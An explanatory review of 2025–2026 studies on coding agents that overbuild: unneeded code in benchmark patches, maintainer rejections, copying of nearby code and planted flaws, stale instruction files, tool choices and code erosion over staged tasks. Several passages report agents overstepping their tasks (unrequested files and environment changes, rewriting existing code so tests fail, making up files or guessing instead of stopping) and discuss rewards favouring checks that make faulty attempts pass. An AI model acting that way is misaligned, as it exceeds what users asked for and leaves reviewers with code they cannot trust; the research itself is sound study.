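The scores also depend on the tests, whichever rule is used. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, less than half of the developers' own code counted as needed. Tests can also make unnecessary code count as needed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because each was written to check one specific change. Such a test could fail when a block is removed even though the task did not require what the block does.

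Still, the method identifies unneeded code better than block size does. Goel and colleagues checked which of the agents' blocks lay outside every function the developers had changed, a rough sign that a developer would not have written them. When they paired a block outside those functions with one inside, the unneeded label picked out the outside block about 72% of the time, counting ties as half, while block size did no better than guessing. But fewer than half of the blocks flagged as unneeded lay outside those functions, and the researchers have not yet had people judge whether a reviewer would remove the flagged blocks.

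### Consequences for correctness

Most of the agents' unneeded code changed the program's behaviour, so it could break the program as well as waste a reviewer's time. Goel and colleagues ran their test programs on 3,559 of the unneeded blocks and found that 89% had such an effect, for instance raising an error for an unusual input or suppressing an error. Classifying some of the same blocks with a second language model gave a share of 81%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

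A change in behaviour can be correct. For 35% of the blocks, the developer patch behaved as the agent's did, so the agent had probably repaired something that the tests missed. For 45%, it behaved as if the block were absent, so these blocks are the most likely to have added behaviour that nobody requested. Nobody has established how many of them are bugs, how many are harmless and how many are improvements.

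Mistakes in unneeded code are also more likely to go unnoticed. The agents' own tests caught 73% of the artificial bugs planted in needed code but only 31% of those planted in unneeded code. The benchmark's tests caught 83% and 31%. The gap for the benchmark's tests is partly expected, because the researchers classed code as unneeded when those tests passed without it. They did not use the agents' tests to classify code, so the gap for those tests is better evidence that agents test their additions less thoroughly than the fix itself.

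Wang and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to compare successful patches with the developers' patches and list differences in behaviour. Both models found at least one difference in 57% of patches. About a fifth of patches left out something the developers' patch did, and more than a tenth made functional changes unrelated to the problem. However, the problem reports were often vague enough to allow more than one correct solution.

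Maintainers' judgement is more direct evidence of code quality. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 agent patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, gave their main reason. They were not told whether a person or an agent had written it.

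The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. METR measured that strictness by also giving them 47 developer patches that the projects had merged, of which they accepted 68%.

METR sorted the main reasons for rejection into three groups: the patch did not fix the reported problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, which included verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus produced fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

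The merge study does not measure how often agents overbuild, because maintainers would have selected "code quality" whether they objected to a needless helper function or a badly chosen name. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their patches after a review. The newest model METR included was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, while Goel and colleagues tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

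### Needless structure, files and installations

Only Wang and colleagues in this group counted needless abstraction separately. They had the same two language models explain why some successful patches were longer than the developers'. One of the five categories the models could choose from was "overengineered", which covered new classes, functions or modules absent from the developer patch, flexibility that the task did not require, extra layers such as wrappers, and groundwork for future extensions.

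The models labeled about 10% of the longer patches as having needless abstraction, around 60% as having verbose code, 50–65% as having changes beyond the task, and 20–30% each as having overly defensive code and excessive documentation. A patch could receive several labels. The share of all successful patches with needless abstraction must be lower than 10%, since the models labeled only those longer than the developer's.

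The instructions probably inflated these figures. They told the models to assume that the developer patch was the best and smallest solution and to give at least one reason for every longer patch, so a model could not answer that the extra length was justified. On the other hand, most of the tasks were small repairs, which rarely give an agent a reason to design a new layer.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined the code agents wrote and also what they did to the project and the machine. The researchers gave ten combinations of agent and model simple, tightly defined tasks, such as filling in a missing function, deleting a file, moving code between files, or running or testing an existing function. They compared the files before and after each run to find those that nobody had requested. Another language model read the logs and flagged unnecessary changes to the environment,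 such as installing packages or altering the system configuration.

| Task | Runs with unrequested files | Runs with unnecessary environment changes |
|---|---|---|
| Write a missing function | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Delete or move code and files | 0–7% | 1–16% |
| Run or test a function | 3–79% | 1–53% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the ten combinations. Both high figures come from tasks that asked the agent to run or test something. In those runs, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 left unrequested files 79% of the time, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary environment changes 53% of the time. An agent that has to test a function may reasonably write a test script, so many of the leftover files are probably untidiness rather than overbuilding. When the task was to write code, as it usually is for a patch, both rates were 10% or less.

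The 53% includes installations along with other actions, such as switching the project to another version with a Git command. Do and colleagues do not report installations separately, so the figure also cannot be used as a rate of needless installations. An installed package leaves future maintainers with another library to update only if the product depends on it, not if it was installed just to run a test.

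With the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, unrequested files appeared in 5.5% of the run-or-test tasks under the smolagents harness and in 78% under OpenHands. Goel and colleagues compared the code itself and found that the necessity precision of a model's patches hardly changed when the model worked in Claude Code, Codex or another harness instead of Copilot CLI. The two studies used different tasks and models, but they suggest that leftover files depend heavily on the harness, while unneeded code in the fix depends more on the model.

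### What a bug fix leaves out

The developer patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. An agent making a change that small rarely has to decide where to filter a list, whether to add a library or how many layers a feature needs, because the project's developers made those decisions long before. Low rates of needless abstraction in bug fixes are therefore weak evidence of how an agent designs something new.

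The removal method would have trouble judging design even in larger tasks, because it tests each block against the rest of the same patch. The overbuilt search for 300 invoices fails without the new endpoint, so the endpoint counts as needed, as do the function that calls it and the database query behind it. The cache might count as unneeded, since the search works without it, but most of the patch would count as needed even though a filter of a few lines could replace all of it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a group of blocks may be removable together when no single block is. For the invoice search, removing the group would not be enough, because somebody would also have to write the filter.

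New files are also a problem, because each one counts as a single block. If an agent puts a 500-line general search system in a new file and the page uses 20 of those lines, all 500 count as needed.

Dependencies are even harder to detect. Goel and colleagues' main measure leaves out configuration files, which include many of the files that list a project's packages. They also ran the SWE-bench Verified tests in ready-made copies of each project's environment. A patch that imported a library missing from that environment would normally fail the tests, and so would not be among the successful patches they analysed. The benchmark can therefore make needless libraries look rarer than they are in ordinary work, where the libraries an agent installs stay in place.

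DeepSWE is closer to everyday development because its tasks add features and its patches have about six times as many blocks. Agents' patches contain a larger share of unneeded code there, which fits the idea that agents overbuild more when they have more freedom, but developers' patches show the same increase. Each DeepSWE task has a developer's solution, so researchers could compare its design with the agent's, for example by counting the layers, libraries and network calls in each. Goel and colleagues compared only the share of blocks that each patch needed.

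## Experiments on what agents take from the surrounding codebase

The agent in the invented invoice example built a server search because the neighbouring products page had one. To find out whether real agents do this, researchers have to give an agent the same task in copies of a project that differ only in the nearby code. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026 and found that agents readily copy nearby code. No group planted an unneeded library or server call, so the results are only indirect evidence about overbuilding.

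### Small choices in a small project

For *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small web service for managing tasks and projects. It had three endpoints for tasks and three for projects, each in its own file. They asked agents to add an endpoint that returns a single task. Two of the agents were Claude models in Claude Code and two were GPT models in Codex.

The researchers chose six details that an agent could handle in either of two ways, both of which pass the tests. One was whether to return a record directly or inside a wrapper:

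```
{"id": 1, "title": "Call the bank"}
{"data": {"id": 1, "title": "Call the bank"}}
```

Another was whether to return a numeric ID unchanged or convert it to text. A third was whether to look up a priority's label in a table or use a chain of "if" statements.

The researchers deleted all six existing endpoints, so the agents had no example to follow. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents chose the more direct form (no wrapper, no conversion and a lookup table). When the researchers restored the endpoints and rewrote all six to use the other form, the agents used that form in 359 of 360 runs. They never used the lookup table, which they had chosen in 59 of 60 runs without the examples.

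Nearby code can therefore make an agent's work more complicated than it would otherwise be. That doesn't make the wrapper overbuilding, since programs that call the service may expect every reply to have one, and a single endpoint without it would be a nuisance. The prompt for the runs with existing endpoints also asked agents to follow the existing code's conventions, so an agent that left out the wrapper would have disobeyed it.

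The researchers repeated part of the experiment in four open-source projects, giving agents no guidance about the choice. All 945 working endpoints that the researchers could classify handled errors the same way as the existing endpoints for that resource. Agents copied the wrapper less consistently. They added it in 148 of 210 runs when the existing endpoints used it, and never when the existing endpoints didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it out in all 30 runs on one Go project whose endpoints had it.

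The location of the examples made a large difference. In the table, the planted form appears in some of the files for one resource, and all the files for the other resource use the opposite form.

| Files with the planted form | Runs that copied it from task files | Runs that copied it from project files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

Which file contained the example also mattered. When Sonnet 4.6 had to choose between two styles of field name, it copied the example's style in 11 of 15 runs if one example was in the file that lists tasks, but in none if two examples were in the other task files. The experiment does not show why that one file had so much influence.

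These figures don't show whether an agent would ignore the products page in the invoice example. The products page is like the project files, but in the experiment the task files always offered a competing example. The invoices page has no search box yet, so the products page is the only example. Zhu, Xu and colleagues did not test that situation.

### Copying a flaw along with the style

Whether a wrapper is good design is often debatable. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting security flaws in one version of the nearby code, which made that version plainly worse.

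In the first experiment, agents wrote a small web application in a folder beside up to five finished ones. The new application did not depend on the others, and the prompt did not mention them. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure ones reduced the share of new applications that were both working and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

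The second experiment used real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code from a place where it is easy to make a memory error and asked the agent to fill the gap. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check and one in which it didn't. Across 20 such pairs, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The researchers suggest that the effect was larger than in the first experiment because the agent could not complete the task without reading the surrounding code.

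Agents seem to pick up specific patterns that fit the task, rather than simply becoming careless when the surrounding code is bad. In an experiment where the flaws in the neighbouring code could not occur in the new application, that code had only small and inconsistent effects.

The researchers also asked three of the agents why they had written the flawed code, and 76.5% of the answers cited another place in the project with a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, as in Lillich's case, but here the controlled comparison points to the same cause. When the researchers asked the agents to review their code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so they were often capable of avoiding it. Karpathy's models likewise simplified their code as soon as he asked.

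### The instruction to match surrounding code

Some harnesses include instructions to imitate the surrounding code. In July 2026, for its newer models, Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every request. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the old prompt had strict rules about comments, such as writing none by default. The new one includes the instruction "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" and lists comment density, naming and idioms as things to match. Anthropic explained that a fixed rule is wrong for some projects, since very complex code may need long comments. It measured no loss on its coding evaluations, but that result is for the whole cut, not this instruction alone.

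Matching the surrounding code helps when that code reflects a decision that still holds. For instance, an agent that does this will use the project's existing date library instead of adding another. Consistent names and error handling also save reviewers' time.

The same habit spreads a poor design when the existing code is bad, or when it is good for a reason that doesn't apply to the new task. Sun and colleagues found that telling agents to follow the structure and style of the existing applications increased both the benefit of secure ones and the harm from insecure ones. For the model GLM 5.3, the harm doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. Compared with that instruction, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced both the harm and the benefit. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, whether it was secure or not.

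Anthropic's line is narrower than the instruction Sun and colleagues tested, because it does not mention structure. An agent could match the products page's names and comments and still filter the invoices in the browser. But it would have to recognise that the products page searches on the server because there are 80,000 products, and the search code may not mention that number.

### When written instructions contradict the code

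Agents copy the surrounding code much less when the project has a written rule. Many projects include an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness gives to the agent at the start of each session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines what happens when this file is out of date. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them.

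When the file conflicted with the existing code, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote the existing code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions to give existing code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4%.

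Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that text hidden in a file or web page cannot take control of an agent. The reversal fits this account, because the added sentence is an instruction. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) also found that agents followed a written standard rather than code that contradicted it in all 39 trials, even when the standard led to worse code.

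Agents therefore seem to follow nearby code mainly where nobody has specified what to do. A written rule could also cause overbuilding. If the billing site's instruction file still required every search to go through the server, an agent might build the endpoint even if every other page had switched to filtering in the browser.

### Installing a tool or writing the code

These experiments all concern details inside a function or an endpoint. Amplifying, a firm that studies which products coding agents choose, has examined the larger decision of whether to adopt an outside tool.

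Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code open-ended requests such as "add user authentication" in four new projects. The requests covered 20 categories of tool and never named a product. Running three models three times each produced 2,430 responses. Other instances of Claude Code then read the responses and identified a main choice in 2,073 of them. Custom code written for the project was the most common choice, at 252 (12%), followed by GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and releases automatically, at 152.

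Custom code came first partly because the researchers added up its answers across 12 categories, whereas GitHub Actions could be chosen only in its own. They checked 50 of the custom answers by hand and judged about 80% to be genuine, so custom code's true share is probably nearer 10%.

The figure is also a poor measure of dependencies. The custom login systems that Claude Code wrote for the Python project used two outside libraries, one for passwords and one for login tokens, so the agent sometimes installed libraries even when its choice counted as "custom". The other 88% of choices also include necessary ones, such as a payment provider for someone who asks for payment processing.

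Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) repeated the requests with Claude Fable 5. Custom code made up 21.4% of its choices, compared with 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest change from Sonnet 4.5 was in caching, where Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache and Fable 5 did so in 57% of its answers.

In one pair of answers, Fable 5's solution was clearly simpler than that of the older Sonnet 4.5. Both models were asked to add caching to a small Python service. Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate data store, with a backup in-memory cache for when Redis was unavailable. It also proposed a package for handling uploaded forms, which caching does not need. Fable 5 wrote a small in-memory cache with no new packages, on the grounds that the service ran as a single process.

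Custom code can be overbuilt too. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off. If a team only wants to hide an unfinished activity feed, one setting may be enough:

```
const showFeed = process.env.SHOW_ACTIVITY_FEED === "true";
```

When asked to "add feature flags" to a new web application, Fable 5 built a central list of flags with descriptions and default values, a way to override each flag, rules that limit features to certain subscription plans, an endpoint, and a component that passes the flags to the pages. The plan rules matched a subscription field the agent had found in the project. This added no dependencies, but it was a lot of structure for an application that had no database yet. A real team may still have wanted it, because the request included no requirements.

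About a third of Fable 5's custom solutions (53 of 163) named a commercial or open-source product that could replace them later. Some included code to make the replacement easier, such as a function for sending error reports to a different service. Preparing for a future need in this way goes against YAGNI unless it adds no complexity. Fable 5 also had a practical reason to avoid some services, explaining in one answer that it had written its own login system because only the user could create the account the hosted service required. The rise in custom code therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for simpler designs.

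In 13 of the 20 categories, Fable 5's most common answer changed with the project's language and framework. For sending email, it usually chose Resend in the Next.js project and wrote its own code in the Python one. Some of these changes were unavoidable, since pytest tests only Python code. The projects also differed in many ways at once, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the agent responded to a real constraint or to a surface pattern.

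Amplifying has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells private benchmarks to software companies that want agents to choose their products. Those companies have more reason to buy the benchmarks if agents seem to be replacing them. Ong and Vikati also acknowledge that having Claude judge Claude's answers could introduce a consistent error.

The choice of categories also affects the headline figure. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) used 12 mostly different categories and five projects. Claude Opus 4.6 chose custom code 33% of the time, compared with 13.7% on the original requests, and Codex chose it 28% of the time. Codex picked Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of answers about feature flags, while Claude Code never did. Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of answers about JavaScript tools, compared with 13% for Codex. Amplifying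 notes that these are correlations and leaves the cause open.

Older models run outside agents used a narrow range of libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 525 Python tasks with no existing project to read. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt told models to use an external library, so this doesn't measure how often they add needless dependencies, although other wordings produced similar preferences.

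### Clean and messy versions of the same project

If agents copy what they see, they should write messier code in messier projects. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, came close to testing this. They made a clean and a messy version of each of six projects. The two versions behaved the same way but differed in how many faults a code analyser reported. They had agents make clean code messier in three projects, for instance by duplicating logic and adding dead code, and tidy messy code in the other three. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

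The pass rate was nearly the same on clean code (91.3%) and messy code (92.1%). On clean code, the agent used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. It also edited 3% fewer lines, but individual runs varied too much for such a small difference to support a conclusion. For example, ten runs of one task on the same clean project used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens.

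Two of the tasks show why the effect of tidying varied. In the first, the agent had to add a note to each instruction printed by a tool that displays compiled Java programs. The messy version handled the instructions in two functions, each several hundred lines long. The clean version split each function into about ten named helpers. With the clean version, the agent could search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens and edited 31% fewer lines.

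In the other task, the agent had to limit how many jobs a computing cluster could run at once. The tidying process had left the main logic unchanged and moved the surrounding code into extra helper functions. The agent used 8% more input tokens on this "clean" version, because it had more places to read and the central function was no easier to follow. Abstraction helped when it made the relevant code easier to find, but otherwise gave the agent more to read.

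Trivedi and Schmitt did not run the analyser on the code the agent wrote, so they cannot say whether messy projects led to messier patches. They work for SonarSource, which sells that analyser and would benefit from evidence that clean code saves money.

### Four possible causes

Imitation is only one explanation for overbuilding. The others concern what a model learned in training and how much of the project it reads.

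| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Agents imitate nearby code | Changing the nearby code changes the design, even if the task stays the same |
| Agents prefer what was common in their training data | The same popular designs turn up in unrelated projects, even where the local code points elsewhere |
| Training rewards passing tests but not simplicity | Extra code appears without any example nearby, and becomes rarer if training penalises it |
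| Agents read too little of the project | Agents rebuild what the project already has, and do so less when they see the relevant file |

The experiments with planted patterns are strong evidence that agents copy the surrounding code when making small choices, but imitation cannot be the only cause of unnecessary code. In the experiments on planted bugs in single Python functions, the models had no surrounding project to copy and still added validation, fallbacks and new features.

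Training data could explain habits of that kind. Twist and colleagues suggest it as one likely reason their models chose from a narrow range of libraries. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent whose habits apparently overrode the local code in a project tied to old versions of Django, a web framework. The agent assumed a newer version without checking which one was installed, and wrote a method in a style that did not fit the project. Frequency in the training data is a weaker explanation for why Claude models came to write their own caches instead of using Redis. Redis dates from 2009, so the older and newer models had all seen plenty of it. Popularity in the training data is also hard to separate from quality, because good tools tend to become popular.

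In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the score depends only on tests, a two-line fix and a 60-line fix that both pass get the same reward. An extra check that occasionally makes a faulty attempt pass raises the average reward slightly, so training could gradually make such checks more common. This reward-based explanation would fit the finding that agents write most of their unneeded code while making the fix, not while exploring. But the evidence is circumstantial, because none of the experiments described above trained a model. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalise unneeded code in only one.

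There is better evidence that agents miss or ignore what a project already contains. According to *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), agents often ignore existing code in their pull requests and add new code that does the same job. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) also reports that agents systematically fail to reuse code, and argues that benchmarks based on pass rates cannot detect this. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to update programs for invented libraries. In 154 trials, the models had to work without seeing the files or the rules, and none completed the task. When the prompt included this information, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine of the 12 requirements. When a fact was missing, agents often guessed a value or made up a file instead of stopping.

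An agent that never opens the file that loads the invoices can't tell that the browser already has all 300 of them. But reading more code doesn't always help. Claude Code read the code that contradicted the instruction file, described the conflict and followed the instructions anyway, and Sun and colleagues' agents copied flaws from code they had read. An agent that reads the products page but not the invoice loader may do worse than one that reads neither.

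The invoice task could help separate these explanations. Researchers could prepare two copies of the billing site, one with a products page that searches on the server and one with a products page that filters in the browser. In half of the runs on each copy, they would include the file that loads the invoices in the prompt. If agents built the same kind of search as the products page, that would support imitation. If they built a server search in both copies, the cause would more likely lie in training. If the server search became rare once agents saw the invoice loader, they had probably been reading too little of the code. The experiment could not separate the effects of training data and rewards, because that would require control over how the model was trained.

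## Experiments in which code is extended again and again

The experiments described so far ended when an agent finished a single task, so they missed most of the problems a poor design causes, which appear when someone changes the code later. The overbuilt billing site, for example, shows the right invoices at first, but when the company decides to hide cancelled ones, someone has to change two queries instead of one.

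The next change can also show that extra structure was worth building. Suppose an agent writes a program that searches Python files, and ten places in the code assume that every file is Python. This may be the simplest program that works for that task. If the next request is to search JavaScript files too, the agent has to find and edit all ten places, whereas a program that kept its languages in one list would need only one new entry. If that request never comes, building the list was a little unnecessary work. Researchers therefore have to request further changes to measure how much work a design creates later.

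### A program that grows in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, with three to eight per problem. The agent starts in an empty folder and writes a program for the first stage. At each later stage it receives new requirements and has to extend its own program. Each stage is a new session with no record of the earlier conversation, so the agent can learn about its past decisions only by reading the code.

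The requirements describe what a user of the program would see, such as its commands and output, and leave the internal design to the agent. The agent sees the examples in the requirements but not the tests. Because the agent makes all the main design decisions, it has far more room to build too much or too little than in a typical bug-fix benchmark.

One of the problems is a tool for searching code, which grows over five stages:

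1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or a regular expression, which is a formula that describes a pattern of characters.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files, and a rule can apply to some languages only.
3. It matches the structure of code. The pattern `$X == $X`, for example, would find any comparison of something with itself, because both placeholders must stand for the same text.
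4. It selects particular kinds of code and can correct what it finds.
5. It supports Go, Rust and Java as well.

An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through the first version creates extra work for itself at stages 2 and 5. One that relies entirely on regular expressions has to add a second way of searching at stage 3, because they can't reliably recognise the structure of code. In one agent's final program, a single 117-line function contained separate branches for each kind of rule and each source of matches.

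An agent that followed YAGNI would not have produced the 117-line function. It would have ignored other languages at stage 1, when nobody had mentioned them, but reorganised the code at stage 2, when it had to support them. Fowler exempts this kind of reorganising from the rule. The function got that long because the agent built only what each stage needed and never reorganised the code.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

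Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function has a "mass", which combines its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) with its length:

```
mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
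```

Take an invented search program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Find matches | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Print the results | 3 | 25 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

Only the function that finds matches has a complexity above 10, so the program's erosion is 120/160, or 0.75.

If the agent splits that function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, the erosion falls to zero. The split improves the code if each half does a distinct job that a reader can understand separately, but erosion would fall just as far if the agent cut the function at an arbitrary point. A program made of dozens of needless wrappers could also score zero. Erosion therefore mostly detects too little structure. A needless layer of abstraction doesn't raise it and may lower it.

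The second measure, verbosity, comes closer to what developers mean by bloat:

```
verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern / all lines
```

If 40 lines of a 200-line program match a wasteful pattern and 30 are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, the verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30. The researchers wrote 137 rules for wasteful patterns, based on code they had observed, general advice and common complaints on social media.

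Some of these judgements are debatable. The printed example of verbose code comes from the search tool and includes a check that skips a file when no rule applies to its language. Without the check, the program would find the same matches but would open and read files unnecessarily.

### How the agents' programs changed

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. These included the tests from all earlier stages, so a mistake at stage 2 can make every later stage count as a failure. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when only the current stage's tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of that stage's main functions counted.

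Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Instructions to avoid such code lowered the starting levels but did little to slow the rise.

The increase in verbosity came mainly from duplication, which grew by 96% between the start and the end. The agents wrote needlessly wordy code from the beginning, but the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

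For a problem called "forge", Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool for managing computing resources. The first version used argparse, a part of Python's standard library that reads the options a user types. By the eighth stage, the agent had replaced argparse with its own loop. Users can write an option as `--role admin` or `--role=admin`, and the loop handled the two forms separately for each of seven options, in 14 nearly identical branches. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92.

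In this function, the agent wrote a parser it didn't need, since the standard library already provided one, but it never moved the repeated branches into one shared function, which would have been useful.

By November 2026, the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research, listed newer models. The table compares some of them, at different effort settings, with two models from the original experiment.

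| Model | Effort | Stages passed (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
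| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

The best strict score has risen only slightly, from 14.8% to 16.3%. Verbosity has improved more, especially for GPT-6 Astra. At higher effort, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both wrote less eroded and less verbose code than at ordinary settings, but this cost three to four times as much, and Opus 5.5 passed slightly fewer stages. The leaderboard does not include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

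### Agents' programs and human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks, sampling up to 30 changes from each project's history. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded as the human code (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19). Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

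Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. The difference was much smaller for verbosity, which rose in 75.5% of the runs and 68% of the human projects. Verbosity rose faster in the agents' code, by 0.0144 per stage against a median of 0.0022 between sampled human changes. But these steps are hard to compare, because a stage adds a batch of features, while a sampled change may fix one line and come years after the previous sample.

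The programs are not directly comparable either. The agents wrote small tools within hours, and nobody reviewed the code or asked for it to be tidied. The human projects have users and maintainers, and many have had years to clean up early mistakes. A small command-line tool may also naturally concentrate its decisions in one or two functions, while a large library spreads them over thousands.

However, popularity and professional upkeep don't seem to explain the low human scores. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) had an average erosion of 0.33 and a verbosity of 0.21, almost the same as famous frameworks. Still, a fair comparison would have programmers solve the same 36 problems in stages without seeing what came next, and nobody has reported doing that.

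A high verbosity score can also reflect a choice that suits the project. The Transformers library, which implements many language models, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average. Its score is high because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models, which repeats a lot of code but lets a developer change one model without affecting the others.

GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 0.16 at its highest effort would be below the human average of 0.19, but this comparison may not be sound because the leaderboard's verbosity scores are inconsistent with its separate figures for wasteful and duplicated lines. The model's erosion of 0.56 is well above the human average.

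### Copied code and scattered code

Larger programs built by agents have too little structure in some places and misplaced structure in others. Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to create ten applications, including a social network, an online shop and a course management system. A person guided the work feature by feature. The applications averaged about 17,000 lines and met 91% of their requirements in manual testing.

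CodeScene, a tool that detects design faults, reported 1,305. The most common were duplicated code (383), functions with too many paths (377) and functions that were too long (171). In an app for learning Chinese vocabulary, one file generated quizzes at three levels of difficulty. It had a separate function for each level and three more for the answer options, with about 150 duplicated lines and 30 unique ones. A developer would have to correct any mistake in the shared logic in three places.

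A simpler solution here would have been an abstraction, such as one function that took the difficulty level as an input. It would have removed most of the duplicates, and it would not have been speculative, because all three levels already existed. An agent can therefore write far more code than a task needs by adding too few abstractions as well as too many.

The applications listed between 4 and 47 dependencies, with an average of 30. Kashif and colleagues consider this similar to industrial practice and give sensible examples, such as libraries for choosing emojis and editing formatted text. They did not check how many dependencies were unnecessary, and they had chosen the main frameworks themselves, so these figures do not show whether Cursor adds too many.

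The researchers also had no human-written version of any application for comparison. Fault counts also depend heavily on the tool. SonarQube, which applies different rules, reported 3,193 faults in the same code after the researchers discarded 1,612 false alarms. Only 133 faults appeared in both tools' results.

*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) studied MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer. The agents wrote five Python applications, including a Pacman game and an online bookstore, each in four versions with increasingly demanding requirements. They divided the code into files but often spread related behaviour across several of them, and made modules depend on other modules that were likely to change. The paper calls this a "Modular Mirage", because the files look separate but a developer cannot change one without changing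 others.

Suppose the billing site had separate files for invoices, customers and searching, and each contained part of the rule about which invoices a user may see. A developer who opened only the search file would find tidy code but miss the rest of the rule. This may be worse than one long function that contains the whole rule.

The prompts influenced this layout, though. In early trials, the agents often put everything into one script or one enormous class, so the researchers added a demand for object-oriented, modular code to every prompt. The mirage is partly a result of asking for structure without specifying where the boundaries should go. Asking an agent for "clean architecture" could have a similar effect.

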